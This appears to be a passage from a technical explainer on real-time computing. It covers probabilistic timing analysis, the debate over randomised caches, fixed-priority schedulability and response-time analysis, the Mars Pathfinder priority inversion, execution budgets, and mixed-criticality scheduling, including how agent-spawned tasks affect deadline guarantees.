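Strictly, $p$ here is the chance that the slowest run in a block exceeds $x_p$, so the chance for a single run is smaller.

With a location of 1,000 cycles and a scale of 10, the shape parameter hardly affects the result at probabilities that tests can check, but dominates it at the probabilities that engineers want.

| Probability of exceeding the time | $\xi = -0.1$ | $\xi = 0$ (Gumbel) | $\xi = 0.1$ |
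|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 1,037 | 1,046 | 1,058 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,075 | 1,138 | 1,298 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1,094 | 1,276 | 2,485 |

At a probability of one in a hundred, the Gumbel curve and the curve with a shape of 0.1 are only 12 cycles apart, so an engineer with a few hundred measurements could easily mistake one for the other. At $10^{-12}$, the curve with a shape of 0.1 gives almost twice the time. On the Gumbel curve, every tenfold reduction in probability adds about 23 cycles. With a shape of 0.1, each reduction adds about 26 per cent more cycles than the one before. A curve with a negative shape has an upper limit, here 1,100 cycles.

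Early work often assumed a Gumbel curve. Edgar later acknowledged in his doctoral thesis that it might not suit every program. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) cites an experiment with a randomised cache in which all three kinds of curve appeared, so assuming only one could produce unsafe estimates. Jiménez Gil and colleagues add that different implementations of the same fitting method have given different answers.

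The theory also assumes that the measurements are independent, so that one run's time does not help predict the next, and that they all come from the same distribution. Measurements on ordinary computers often violate these assumptions, for example when one run leaves data in the cache that speeds up the next. Some researchers therefore refuse to use the result when checks of these assumptions fail. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) treats the figures in such cases as diagnostic outputs, not estimates of running time.

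### The dispute over randomised caches

Two European research projects, PROARTIS and PROXIMA, proposed changing the hardware to suit statistical analysis. Their members argued that static analysis was sound but becoming impractical. In *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis and Its Impact on Processor Architecture*, Kosmidis, Quiñones and colleagues (2014) attribute this to the soaring cost of learning how modern processors work inside. The problem with plain testing was that an engineer has to make several unlucky events happen in the same run and cannot tell how many runs are enough. PROXIMA's *Improving measurement-based timing analysis* (2016) proposes making the hardware produce the unlucky events at random and applying extreme value theory to the results.

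Caches were the main target for randomization. With *random replacement*, the cache evicts a random line instead of the least recently used one. With *random placement*, the hardware randomly assigns each block of memory to a section of the cache when the program starts. The program still computes the same results, and only its timing varies.

Reineke (2014), in *Randomized Caches Considered Harmful in Hard Real-Time Systems*, argued that this makes the problem worse. One objection is that cache misses may not be independent. Suppose a cache has 100 sections that each hold one block, and a program makes ten accesses, alternating between blocks A and B. Random placement puts both blocks in the same section with probability 1/100. In that case they keep evicting each other and all ten accesses miss. Otherwise only the first access to each block misses. Each of the last eight accesses therefore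 has a 1/100 chance of missing. The probability that all ten miss is also $10^{-2}$, because the last eight misses have the same cause. An analyst who treated those eight as independent and multiplied their chances would get $10^{-16}$.

The same example also shows a problem with measurement. If the cache had a million sections, the bad placement would occur once in a million starts, and there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that it never occurred in 10,000 test runs. If it didn't occur, the test results would look the same as those of a harmless program that never has more than two cache misses. A method that relies only on the measured times must therefore either reject both programs or give them the same estimate, which would be too low for the first program or far too high for the harmless one. Reineke admits that a million sections is unrealistic, but says that four blocks competing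 for three places in a cache with 100 sections lead to similar results.

He also questioned whether randomness was needed. The early form of the method emptied the cache before each run and kept input-dependent accesses out of it. An ordinary cache then behaves identically on every run along a given path, so one measurement shows its worst behaviour on that path, while a randomised cache needs hundreds of measurements.

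Mezzetti, Ziccardi and colleagues replied for the defenders in *Randomized Caches Can Be Pretty Useful to Hard Real-Time Systems* (2015), with PROXIMA funding. They conceded that existing calculations couldn't handle the dependence created by random placement, but saw no reason why later ones shouldn't. They also pointed out that a measurement on an ordinary cache is valid only for one arrangement of the program in memory. Relinking the software or adding a module can change which blocks compete for the same section of the cache. Ordinary caches also have bad cases. If a loop cycles through three blocks and the cache holds two, evicting the least recently used block makes every access a miss. Random replacement usually turns some of those misses into hits.

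Mezzetti and colleagues accepted that Reineke's objection about rare cache placements was valid when he wrote it, but they say that Abella, Quiñones and colleagues (2014) have since answered it in *Heart of Gold*. Engineers use the cache's design to calculate how likely the bad placement is, then add test runs until the chance of never seeing it is acceptably small. If the probability is one in a million per run, bringing that chance below $10^{-12}$ takes about 28 million runs. At 1 ms each, the runs take about eight hours, which is practical for a short task.

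This answer works because the engineers know the probabilities they built into the hardware. They do not know the probabilities of the inputs the system will meet, and Jiménez Gil and colleagues regard this as a central unsolved problem. The slowest paths often handle abnormal events that would be dangerous to reproduce, such as a burst tyre that a steering system must respond to. If no test includes a burst tyre, the measured times give no information about that path, even with a better curve or a random cache. Defenders have developed ways to estimate the effect of untested paths from the tested ones, and they argue that randomised hardware makes this easier by smoothing out abrupt changes in timing.

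Jiménez Gil and colleagues list 15 open problems, from choosing test inputs to justifying the result to a certifier. Cucu-Grosjean, a co-author, had earlier helped develop the method, so the paper is partly self-criticism. They conclude that randomised hardware does not guarantee the statistical assumptions or solve any of the 15 problems.

### Building the processor to be predictable

Engineers can also choose hardware that is easy to model. The Kalray MPPA-256, a many-core processor, has caches that evict the least recently used line, a policy that Reineke says was chosen for predictability.

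*Precision-timed* (PRET) processors go further and include timing in the chip's specification, so programmers can rely on it. A typical design runs several programs in strict rotation, starting one instruction from each in turn. Each instruction finishes, or nearly finishes, before the next one from the same program begins, so the processor doesn't need to predict branches. With four programs in rotation, each gets one cycle in four. If the rotation is fixed, this is true even when only one program is running, so that program loses up to three quarters of the chip's speed in exchange for predictable timing.

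A *time-division bus* applies the same idea to communication between cores and memory. Each core may use the bus only in its own time slot. If four cores have slots of 10 cycles each, a request that just misses its slot waits nearly 40 cycles, even if the other cores are idle. But the other cores can't make it wait longer, so the analyst can bound the delay without knowing what they run. Private memories remove the wait for any program and data that fit in them, but somebody has to decide what goes there, and the other cores can't use space that one core leaves empty.

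Sullivan and colleagues measured how far apart promised and typical performance can be for shared memory. The worst case occurs when every request goes to a different row of the same bank. If each request fetches 64 bytes and the bank needs a time $t_{RC}$ between rows, the guaranteed rate is

$$BW_g = \frac{64\ \text{bytes}}{t_{RC}}.$$

With a $t_{RC}$ of 60 nanoseconds, the guaranteed rate is about 1.07 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The four computers' measured rates were between 0.94 and 1.32 GB/s, although their peak rates ranged from 12.8 to 204.8 GB/s. On the Jetson, the guaranteed rate is about half a per cent of the peak. Newer memory has higher peak rates mainly because it has more banks, and each bank is hardly faster than before.

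If a system limits the other cores' total traffic so that even this worst case is harmless, it wastes most of the memory's capacity. Sullivan and colleagues built a regulator that sets a separate limit for each bank and tested it in a simulated processor. Programs without deadlines did 5.74 times as much work on average as under a limit on total traffic, and the real-time programs had the same protection. Much of the lost performance in this case came from limiting total traffic instead of the traffic to each bank. Valsan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about caches. They let the operating system limit how many misses each core could have in progress, and in simulation this greatly improved isolation with little loss of overall speed.

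### What kind of claim each method supports

An engineer with predictable hardware and a correct model of it can prove that the sensor routine never takes more than 600 cycles on any run. A run of 601 cycles would show that the proof or one of its assumptions was wrong. An observed maximum of 480 cycles shows only that no test took longer, and adding a margin doesn't turn it into a bound. A hybrid figure rests partly on path analysis, but it is still an estimate because the times of the code fragments come from tests.

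The meaning of a probability of $10^{-12}$ is less obvious. *On the Meaning of pWCET Distributions and their use in Schedulability Analysis* (Davis, Burns and Griffin, 2017) explains it with two imaginary programs, each of which reads ten numbers from 1 to 6. If the sum of the numbers is odd, the first program takes 40 cycles. If the sum is even, it executes ten instructions, each of which takes a random time from 1 to 6 cycles, like the roll of a die. The second program has no randomness and looks up its running time in a table with an entry for each of the roughly 60 million possible inputs. Half the entries are 40 and the others are totals of ten dice rolls, in an unknown order.

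The dice program has at most about a 1 in 60,000 chance of taking more than 55 cycles on any run, whatever numbers it reads. One slow run doesn't make the next more likely to be slow. The table program always takes more than 55 cycles on a few particular inputs, so if the system keeps supplying one of them, every run will be slow.

Someone who only measures the table program doesn't know which inputs these are. The statistical probability is therefore a measure of confidence that the WCET is below some figure, not the rate at which slow runs will occur. According to Davis and colleagues, one run above the figure reduces that confidence to zero. The difference also matters when engineers add up the times of several runs. For the dice program, the chance that two runs in a row both exceed 55 cycles is at most about 1 in 3.6 billion, since the rolls are independent. For the table program, two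 slow runs may be as likely as one, so engineers can't multiply the probabilities.

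## How is it shown that all tasks on a machine meet their deadlines?

Once every task has a timing bound, schedulability analysis calculates how long each task may have to wait for the others. In an invented example, a small wheeled robot has one processor and three tasks. All times are in milliseconds.

| Task | Timing bound $C$ | Period $T$ | Deadline $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision check | 1 | 4 | 4 |
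| Steering | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Planner | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The deadline is measured from the task's release. Some tasks are released by events, such as alarms, rather than by a timer. For these *sporadic* tasks, $T$ is the minimum time between releases.

Liu and Layland published the basic theory in 1973, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*. They assumed a single processor that can interrupt any task to run a more urgent one. Every task with a hard deadline is released at regular intervals and must finish each run before its next release. No task's release depends on whether another task has started or finished. Each task always takes the same time to run. This time can be read as the task's maximum and includes switching between tasks. Any other programs only start the system or recover it from a failure, and have no hard deadlines. Liu and Layland considered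 regular releases and constant running times perhaps the most important of these assumptions and the hardest to defend.

### The worst moment to start

Suppose the robot's engineers give the collision check the highest priority, then steering, then the planner. The releases of the three tasks can line up in many ways, but Liu and Layland proved that the engineers need to check only one. A task's response time is longest when it is released at the same time as every higher-priority task, a moment they called the *critical instant*. If steering is released shortly after the planner, moving steering's release earlier either doesn't change when the planner finishes or adds steering work that delays it.

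The engineers can therefore release all three tasks at time 0 and follow the schedule. The collision check runs until 1 ms and steering until 3 ms. The planner then runs until the next collision check interrupts it at 4 ms, and again from 5 to 6 ms. Steering runs again until 8 ms and the collision check until 9 ms. The planner runs for its last millisecond and finishes at 10 ms, 2 ms before its deadline.

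This priority order is *rate-monotonic*: tasks with shorter periods have higher priority. Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed order meets all the deadlines under their assumptions, this one does too. In their example, one task runs every 2 units of time and another every 5, and each needs 1 unit. If the more frequent task has priority, the other could take up to 2 units without a missed deadline. If the less frequent task has priority, neither could take longer than 1 unit, because both would have to finish within the first 2 units.

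### Adding up shares of the processor

There is also a quick test that doesn't require following a schedule. A task that needs $C$ out of every $T$ milliseconds uses a fraction $C/T$ of the processor, and the sum of these fractions is the *utilisation* $U$. Liu and Layland proved that $n$ tasks in rate-monotonic order always meet their deadlines if

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C_i}{T_i} \le n\left(2^{1/n} - 1\right).$$

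The limit is about 0.828 for two tasks and 0.780 for three, and it falls towards 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) as the number of tasks grows.

A task can miss its deadline even on a processor that is idle part of the time. Suppose one task takes 4 ms every 10 ms and another takes 6 ms every 14 ms, for a utilisation of just under 0.83, leaving the processor idle about 17 per cent of the time. If they start together, both are done at 10 ms. But if the second task takes 6.1 ms, it is still unfinished at 10 ms, when the first task interrupts it for 4 ms. The second task then finishes at 14.1 ms, just after its deadline, because the processor's idle time all comes later.

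The robot's utilisation is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2}{6} + \frac{3}{12} = 0.833,$$

which is above the three-task limit of 0.780. This doesn't mean that the robot will miss a deadline, only that the quick test can't settle the question. The limit has to cover the most awkward combination of periods. If every period divides evenly into all the longer ones, for instance, tasks can use the whole processor.

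Another way to use the whole processor is to let priorities change as the system runs. *Earliest-deadline-first* scheduling always runs the task whose deadline is nearest. Liu and Layland proved that, under their assumptions, it meets every deadline if and only if $U \le 1$. No method can do better, because when $U > 1$ the tasks need more processor time than is available.

Liu and Layland compared the methods on three tasks with periods of 3, 4 and 5 units, where the first two each run for 1 unit per period. For all deadlines to be met, the third task can run for at most 1 unit per period under rate-monotonic priorities and about 2.08 under earliest-deadline-first. The limit is 2 units if only the most frequent task keeps a fixed priority and the other two are scheduled by deadline. They considered this mixture practical because the interrupt hardware of the time already used fixed priorities.

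### Calculating the response time

For fixed priorities, *response-time analysis* can settle cases that the quick test leaves open. Joseph and Pandya (1986), in *Finding Response Times in a Real-Time System*, published an early version. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, put it in a form that is easy to extend. The longest response time of task $i$ is the smallest $R_i$ that satisfies

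$$R_i = C_i + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j,$$

where $hp(i)$ is the set of tasks with higher priority than $i$. The brackets mean rounding up, so $\lceil R_i/T_j \rceil$ is the most times that task $j$ can start before task $i$ finishes. The sum is the total delay from all those runs.

Since $R_i$ appears on both sides, engineers solve the equation by repeated substitution. For the planner, they can take its own 3 ms as the first guess, count how many times the other tasks could start in that time, add the time those runs take, and use the total as the next guess.

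| Guess | Collision checks | Steering runs | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

The total stops changing at 10 ms, which agrees with the schedule above and is within the 12 ms deadline. The same calculation gives 3 ms for steering and 1 ms for the collision check, so every task on the robot meets its deadline.

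Because the equation rounds up, a small overrun in one task can have a large effect on another, as with the drone's rate-control loop.

The method works for any fixed priority order and for deadlines shorter than the period. Low utilisation does not guarantee that such deadlines are met. Audsley and colleagues point out that if two tasks each have a deadline equal to their own running time, one of them will be late whenever they start together, however idle the processor is on average. The method also covers sporadic tasks unchanged, because it relies only on the minimum time between releases.

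Engineers can also use the test in reverse, to find how long a task may run. *Optimizing over FP/EDF Execution Times* (Bini, 2024) treats running times as quantities the designer can choose, provided every task still meets its deadline. This suits a planner, which can often be given more or less time to search. The longest bound the robot's planner can have is 5 ms. The successive totals are then 5, 9, 12 and 12, so the planner finishes exactly on its deadline. Utilisation is then exactly 1, so no other scheduling method could let the planner run longer.

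### Priority inversion on Mars Pathfinder

In the calculation so far, no task waits for a less urgent one. This changes when tasks share data. Suppose the planner updates a map of obstacles that the collision check also reads. A half-updated map could be wrong, so each task takes a *lock* before using the map, and any other task that needs it must wait until the lock is free. If a task can spend up to $B_i$ waiting in this way, the equation becomes

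$$R_i = C_i + B_i + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j.$$

If the planner holds the lock for at most 2 ms and nothing interrupts it, the collision check should finish within 3 ms. But steering has a higher priority than the planner and can interrupt it while it holds the lock. The collision check then waits for steering as well and can take 5 ms, 1 ms too long. In this *priority inversion*, a less urgent task that doesn't use the lock delays a more urgent one. With many middle-priority tasks, the delay could be far longer than the time any task holds the lock.

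It happened on Mars Pathfinder, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in July 1997 and began resetting its computer a few days later. *What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997) summarised a talk about the fault by David Wilner of Wind River, which made the spacecraft's operating system. Glenn Reeves, who had led the spacecraft's software team, then sent out a first-hand account correcting several details.

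According to Reeves, the computer exchanged data with its instruments in a 125 ms cycle. One high-priority task distributed the incoming data, and another prepared the next exchange and checked that the distribution had finished. The distribution task shared a lock with the low-priority task for the weather instrument. Occasionally, medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The distribution task then missed its deadline because it was waiting for the lock, and the task that checked on it reset the computer. The spacecraft kept the data it had already collected, but the rest of that day's activities had to wait until the next day.

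Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had already described a remedy, *priority inheritance*, in a 1990 paper. While an urgent task waits for a lock, the task that holds the lock runs at the urgent task's priority, so tasks of intermediate priority can't interrupt it. In the robot, this brings the collision check's response time back to 3 ms. But steering may now have to wait for the planner to release the lock, which raises steering's response time from 3 ms to 6 ms, exactly its deadline.

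With simple inheritance, a task that uses several locks may have to wait for each in turn. The *priority ceiling protocol* prevents this by sometimes making a task wait for a free lock. A task then waits for at most one lower-priority task to release a lock, so $B_i$ is the longest time any lower-priority task can hold a relevant lock.

Pathfinder's operating system included priority inheritance, but Wind River had left it off by default for this lock to save time. Jones reports that the spacecraft's engineers chose not to use it. Reeves denies this and says they missed the lock because a standard operating-system function had created it. They had turned on inheritance for other locks. They had seen the fault before landing but couldn't reproduce it, and the computer was busier on Mars than in any test. After the resets, they reproduced the fault in the laboratory in less than 18 hours and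 sent up a change that turned inheritance on. A response-time calculation could have missed the problem too, because the engineers would have had to know about the lock to include it.

### When finishing early makes something late

Most runs finish well before their timing bound, and on several processors this can make the whole job take longer. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied identical processors that work through a fixed priority list. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the first ready task on the list and runs it to the end. Some tasks are not ready until others have finished.

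Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* works through one of his examples, which has nine tasks. The last task on the list takes 9 units of time and can't start until a 3-unit task finishes. Four 4-unit tasks can't start until one particular 2-unit task finishes. The other two tasks take 2 units each and don't have to wait for any other task. On three processors, all nine tasks finish in 12 units, and several changes that should shorten this time lengthen it instead.

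| Set-up | Time to finish everything |
|---|---|
| Three processors | 12 |
| Four processors | 15 |
| Three processors, with some waiting rules removed | 16 |
| Three processors, with every task 1 unit shorter | 13 |

In the original schedule, the 9-unit task starts at time 3, because the four 4-unit tasks are not ready yet, and finishes at time 12. When every task is 1 unit shorter, those four and the long task all become ready at time 2. The four come first on the list, so three of them take all three processors. The long task, now 8 units, can't start until time 5 and finishes at time 13.

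Graham also proved a limit on the damage. If a job takes time $\omega$ on $n$ processors, and $\omega'$ after any combination of shorter tasks, fewer waiting rules, a different list or a change to $n'$ processors, then

$$\frac{\omega'}{\omega} \le 1 + \frac{n-1}{n'}.$$

If the nine tasks finish in 12 units on three processors when each runs for its maximum time, they never take more than 20 units on those processors, however early some of them finish. A deadline of 20 units would therefore be safe, but one of 12 would not, even though the tasks just meet it when they all run for their maximum times.

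When tasks can move between processors, the critical instant is not enough to identify the worst case. *Push Forward* (2018) explains that exact tests are much harder here because nobody has an efficient way to construct that case. Engineers can use conservative tests, which may reject some sets of tasks that would meet their deadlines, or they can assign each task permanently to one core and analyse each core separately. The timing bounds still have to include any delay from shared memory.

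Engineers want a test whose result still holds when conditions are better than specified. Baruah and Burns, in *Sustainable Scheduling Analysis*, call a test *sustainable* if every system that passes it still meets its deadlines when some runs take less time, arrive later, have less delay before they can start, or have longer deadlines. Robustness, by contrast, means coping with conditions worse than those specified.

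Even on one processor, an exact test may pass a system that would miss a deadline if it had less work to do. Baruah and Burns give the example of two tasks that each need 1 unit of processor time and have a deadline 1 unit after release. One is released at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the other at 1, 3, 5 and so on, so they never collide. If the second task is instead released only every 3 units, at 1, 4 and so on, both tasks need the processor at time 4 and one will be late. An exact test would pass the original system, while response-time analysis would reject it because it assumes that both tasks can be released together.

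An early finish can also let a low-priority task take a lock just before a more urgent task needs it, so the urgent task has to wait. Response-time analysis allows for that wait whether or not it happens. Baruah and Burns prove that the method is sustainable, and argue that sustainability matters more to engineers than accepting every system that would work. They add that real systems have failed after an upgrade to a faster processor because their analysis was not sustainable, but acknowledge that published evidence of this is hard to find.

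### What changes when an agent creates its own tasks

Response-time analysis requires very little information about what happens inside each task. The robot's engineers could replace the planner with a completely different program without rechecking whether the collision check and steering meet their deadlines, as long as the new planner takes no more than 5 ms, runs no more often than the old one and holds no lock for longer. This is attractive for AI agents, whose inner workings may be much harder to analyse than their running time.

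But the proof holds only while every task keeps to its assumed rate. If the collision check runs every 3 ms instead of every 4 ms, the longest planner run time that fits drops from 5 ms to 4 ms. A planner that had passed with a bound of 5 ms could now miss its deadline, even though the planner itself hasn't changed.

Even a task with a fixed average rate can cause this problem if it has to wait for a message before it starts. Audsley and colleagues describe a task that runs for 3 ms every 12 ms but may wait up to 4 ms for its message. A lower-priority task needs 6 ms to run and has a deadline of 10 ms. Without the wait, it finishes within 9 ms. But if one message comes 4 ms late and the next comes at once, two runs of the first task start only 8 ms apart. Both can then delay the lower-priority task, so that it finishes after 12 ms and misses its deadline. Engineers can account for this variation,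 called *release jitter*, by replacing $R_i/T_j$ in the equation with $(R_i + J_j)/T_j$, where $J_j$ is the longest wait. They can do so only if they know a limit on the wait.

An agent that creates tasks as it runs is harder to analyze, because the equation requires a complete list of tasks. Liu and Layland's assumptions allow one task to follow another in a fixed pattern. If a helper runs after every third run of the planner, engineers can treat it as an ordinary task with three times the planner's period. But an agent may start helpers depending on what it finds, perhaps one for each route that looks promising.

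Suppose the planner takes 3 ms, each helper takes 1 ms, and the planner needs all the results before its own deadline. Two helpers bring the total to 5 ms, which just fits. A third would push the utilisation above 1, so no scheduling method could guarantee all the deadlines. If helpers can start other helpers, engineers need to limit the total number of helpers as well as how many each one starts, much as they need to limit the depth of recursion to bound a single program's running time.

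If the agent writes the helper's code, the helper has no timing bound until somebody calculates one. This calculation takes far too long for a planner that runs every 12 ms. The engineers also can't know in advance which locks the new code will use. If the planner has to wait for a lower-priority helper, tasks with priorities between the two can delay both, as happened on Pathfinder.

One response is to repeat the schedulability test before each new task starts, and refuse the task if it could make any task miss its deadline. For each new task, the system needs a timing bound and a minimum time between releases, and the agent needs something useful to do if the system refuses the task.

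Another approach is to reserve a fixed amount of time for everything the agent creates. The robot could treat the planner and all its helpers as a single task with 5 ms in every 12 ms. The collision check and steering would still meet their deadlines however many helpers the planner starts, provided that the system stops the planner and its helpers when their time runs out and that the helpers hold no locks those tasks need. The planner would be sure to meet its own deadline only if all its work fits in the 5 ms.

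## What happens when a program runs longer than its limit?

The robot's planner, its helpers, and any task whose timing bound might be wrong need something to stop them when their reserved time runs out.

### Watchdogs, budgets and time partitions

A *watchdog timer* is a hardware counter that counts down to zero and then resets the computer. A program that is running normally keeps restarting the counter, so the reset happens only if the program hangs or falls far behind. On Mars Pathfinder, the task that reset the computer did much the same in software. Engineers can add a watchdog without knowing anything about the program, but it acts late, and the reset also stops every task that was on time.

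An *execution-time budget* limits the processor time a single task can use. The operating system counts that time and suspends the task at the limit until the budget refills. Priorities alone can't set such a limit. The robot's planner has the lowest priority, so it can't delay steering unless they share a lock. But if a fault sent steering into an endless loop, the planner would never run again. If steering had a budget of 2 ms in every 6 ms, the planner would still finish within 10 ms.

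The timing of the refill affects how long a task can run without a break. Suppose a task gets a fresh 2 ms every 6 ms and can save it until needed. It could then run for the last 2 ms of one period and the first 2 ms of the next, holding the processor for 4 ms in a row. A *sporadic server* prevents this by returning used time only one full period after the task began using it. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, can enforce budgets this way. Linux has a related mechanism that also checks total utilisation before it admits a task, though on several cores passing this check doesn't guarantee that tasks meet their deadlines.

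Avionics engineers often fix the whole timetable in advance. ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, divides time into repeating *major frames*, and each major frame into windows called *minor frames*. Each window belongs to one program. When the window ends, the system switches to the next program even if the first has not finished.

Mignerey and colleagues work through a repeating 10 ms timetable by hand, following the rules in the source code of Xen, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. A control program has the first 4 ms, an input/output program the next 2 ms, and two background programs 2 ms each. The control program finishes after 3 ms, and the processor then idles for 1 ms although all the others have work waiting. An interrupt for the input/output program arrives at 16 ms, as its time slot ends, and waits until 24 ms. Xen's general-purpose scheduler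 handles the same interrupt at once, but it can let a background program that has just woken up take the processor from a safety-critical one.

The fixed timetable gives each program the same processor time whatever the other programs do. It doesn't prevent interference from other cores, so a program may get its full 4 ms and still do less work than usual.

### Stopping a program is different from bounding it

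Engineers can put either a timing bound or a budget into the response-time equation. A sound bound guarantees that the task will finish within that time, whereas a budget guarantees only that the task will stop running by then, whether or not it has finished.

A time budget works even for programs that nobody can analyse. In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, Vestal (2007) asks how engineers can be highly confident of a time limit for lightly checked software, which may contain an endless loop. He answers that in avionics practice, the system enforces the limit as the program runs. The same method would work for a learned planner, and limits on an agent's tokens or calls apply the same principle.

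If a program has not produced an answer by its time limit, the system can repeat the last command, as the drone does after a missed run. Some planners keep their best plan so far and can return it whenever they are interrupted. If neither option is available, the system needs a fallback.

Stopping a task can also cause damage. If the planner stops while it holds the lock on the map of obstacles, the collision check can't read the map. If the system releases the lock, the map may be half updated. In *Improving Mixed-Criticality System Consistency and Behavior on Multiprocessor Platforms*, Santy, Nelissen and Goossens (2013) warn that discarding tasks carelessly can make a whole system fail in this way, and propose a more careful way to suspend them. Engineers can let a task finish its update before it stops, but they must then allow for the extra time in the schedule.

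### Two limits for one program

Vestal mainly addresses what to do when engineers have several estimates of a task's longest running time. He conjectures that the more confidence they need in an estimate, the larger it tends to be. The longest time measured in ordinary tests may be good enough if a missed deadline would only be a nuisance. If a missed deadline could destroy the aircraft, engineers need tests designed to provoke the slowest run, or an analysis of the code, and these usually give a larger estimate.

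Each task in his model therefore has a limit for each level of assurance. To check a task, engineers use every task's limit at the level which that task requires:

$$R_i = \sum_{j \in hp(i) \cup \{i\}} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j(L_i),$$

where $L_i$ is the level of assurance that task $i$ needs, and $C_j(L_i)$ is the limit for task $j$ at that level.

Rate-monotonic priorities, which put the most frequent task first, are no longer always the best fixed order. In Vestal's example, one task runs every 2 units of time, with a limit of 1 unit at moderate assurance and 2 at high assurance. A more critical task runs every 4 units and needs 1 unit. If the frequent task has priority, checking the critical task means assuming that the frequent one takes 2 units in every 2, which leaves no time for the critical task. If the critical task has priority, it finishes after 1 unit and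 the frequent task, checked with its moderate-assurance limit, finishes after 2, so both are on time.

Vestal tried his methods on data from three avionics systems. The systems' enforced budgets were on average 21, 34 and 72 per cent above the longest measured times, excluding a few extreme cases in two of the systems. Under conventional analysis, every task could have taken 7 to 24 per cent longer before any missed a deadline. With his methods, the margin was 20 to 76 per cent. He had to guess the tasks' limits at other levels of assurance, and he calls the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

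In Vestal's paper, all the tasks keep running. Later researchers added a rule that the system drops less critical work when a task exceeds its smaller limit. In *Mixed Criticality Systems*, Burns and Davis (2022) trace the best-known version, *adaptive mixed criticality*, to 2011.

In an invented example, a vehicle has a camera task that takes 2 ms every 6 ms and has priority over a more critical braking task. The braking task runs every 10 ms and must finish within 10 ms. It has never taken more than 3 ms in tests, but static analysis gives an upper bound of 7 ms. If braking takes 7 ms, the two tasks need 103 per cent of the processor's time, so no scheduling method could guarantee both. If it takes at most 3 ms, it always finishes within 5 ms, even with the camera task running first.

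Suppose both tasks start together and, at 5 ms, the braking task has used its 3 ms limit without finishing. If the camera task runs again at 6 ms, a braking task that needs 7 ms in total finishes at 11 ms, which is too late. If the system drops the camera task at 5 ms, braking finishes at 9 ms. The vehicle can therefore run the camera task in normal operation and still guarantee braking in the worst case, on a processor too slow to guarantee both.

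### The dropped tasks matter too

In *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, Graydon and Bate doubt that any task is so unimportant that it need never run again after a brief overload. Developers have told them in confidence of highly critical functions that take input from less critical ones. The highly critical functions can tolerate missing input for a while, but only because something restarts the less critical ones.

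They also object that researchers use "criticality" to mean several different things. A function may do harm if it computes a wrong value but none if it is late, so the care taken in building it is a poor guide to whether its deadline should take priority. They recommend separate terms for the importance of a deadline and for confidence in a time limit.

Burns and Davis report one defence of the simple rule, which is that a well-built critical system should never exceed the smaller limits, so the drop is mostly a theoretical possibility that makes the calculation work. This is convincing if those limits are very rarely wrong, but much less so if they are the longest run times observed and an unusual input can make the program run longer. Burns and Davis accept that the switch may happen in less critical applications, such as some in cars.

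Other researchers have changed the rule. Baruah and Burns restart the dropped tasks when the processor is next idle. *EDF-VD Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Systems with Degraded Quality Guarantees* (2016) keeps less critical tasks running as often as before but with smaller budgets, which suits a task that can produce a rougher answer in less time. *Combining Task-level and System-level Scheduling Modes for Mixed Criticality Systems* (2020) runs them less often instead. In the example, the camera task could run every 12 ms after the overrun, and braking would still finish within 9 ms. *Resource Efficient Isolation Mechanisms in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2020) argues that one critical task's overrun rarely means that all the others will too, so there is little reason to penalise every less critical task.

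Practice has been slower to change. None of the ten schedulers that Mignerey and colleagues examined lets engineers label a task's criticality, and none drops work after an overrun in this way. Engineers who use them have to express criticality through priorities, budgets or fixed windows.

### How many missed deadlines a control system can survive

Sometimes the system can do without the late result. The drone stayed stable through four consecutive misses of its rate-control loop. A *weakly hard* constraint specifies this tolerance by allowing a task to miss at most $m$ deadlines in any $k$ consecutive runs. This is stricter than limiting the average miss rate. A task that meets 99 per cent of its deadlines could miss ten in a row and then none for the next 990 runs, which a limit of one miss in any 100 consecutive runs would rule out.

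Control theorists can work out which constraints keep a machine stable. *SparseJSR* (2020) describes the machine's state by a list of numbers and uses one matrix, $A_H$, for the change in that state over a run that finishes on time, and another, $A_M$, for a run that misses. If at most $r$ misses can occur in a row, the machine's history is a chain of blocks

$$A_H A_M^i, \qquad 0 \le i \le r,$$

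each made up of $i$ misses followed by a run on time. The machine is stable if even the worst chain shrinks the state in the long run. The *joint spectral radius* measures the growth rate of that worst chain, and it must be below 1.

The calculation is easy if a single number describes the aircraft's state. An uncorrected disturbance to the X-29 could grow by about 13 per cent between commands. Suppose that each on-time command halves the disturbance (an invented figure). Five missed commands followed by one on time multiply the disturbance by $0.5 \times 1.13^5 = 0.92$, so it shrinks. With six misses, the factor is 1.04 and the disturbance grows. A limit of five misses in any six runs would therefore keep this simplified aircraft stable.

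Describing the state of a real machine takes more than one number, and then analyzing deadline hits and misses separately isn't enough. Two matrices that each shrink the state when applied repeatedly can make it grow when they alternate, so the analysis has to cover every allowed order of hits and misses. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) gives a stability bound for linear systems under arbitrary weakly hard constraints.

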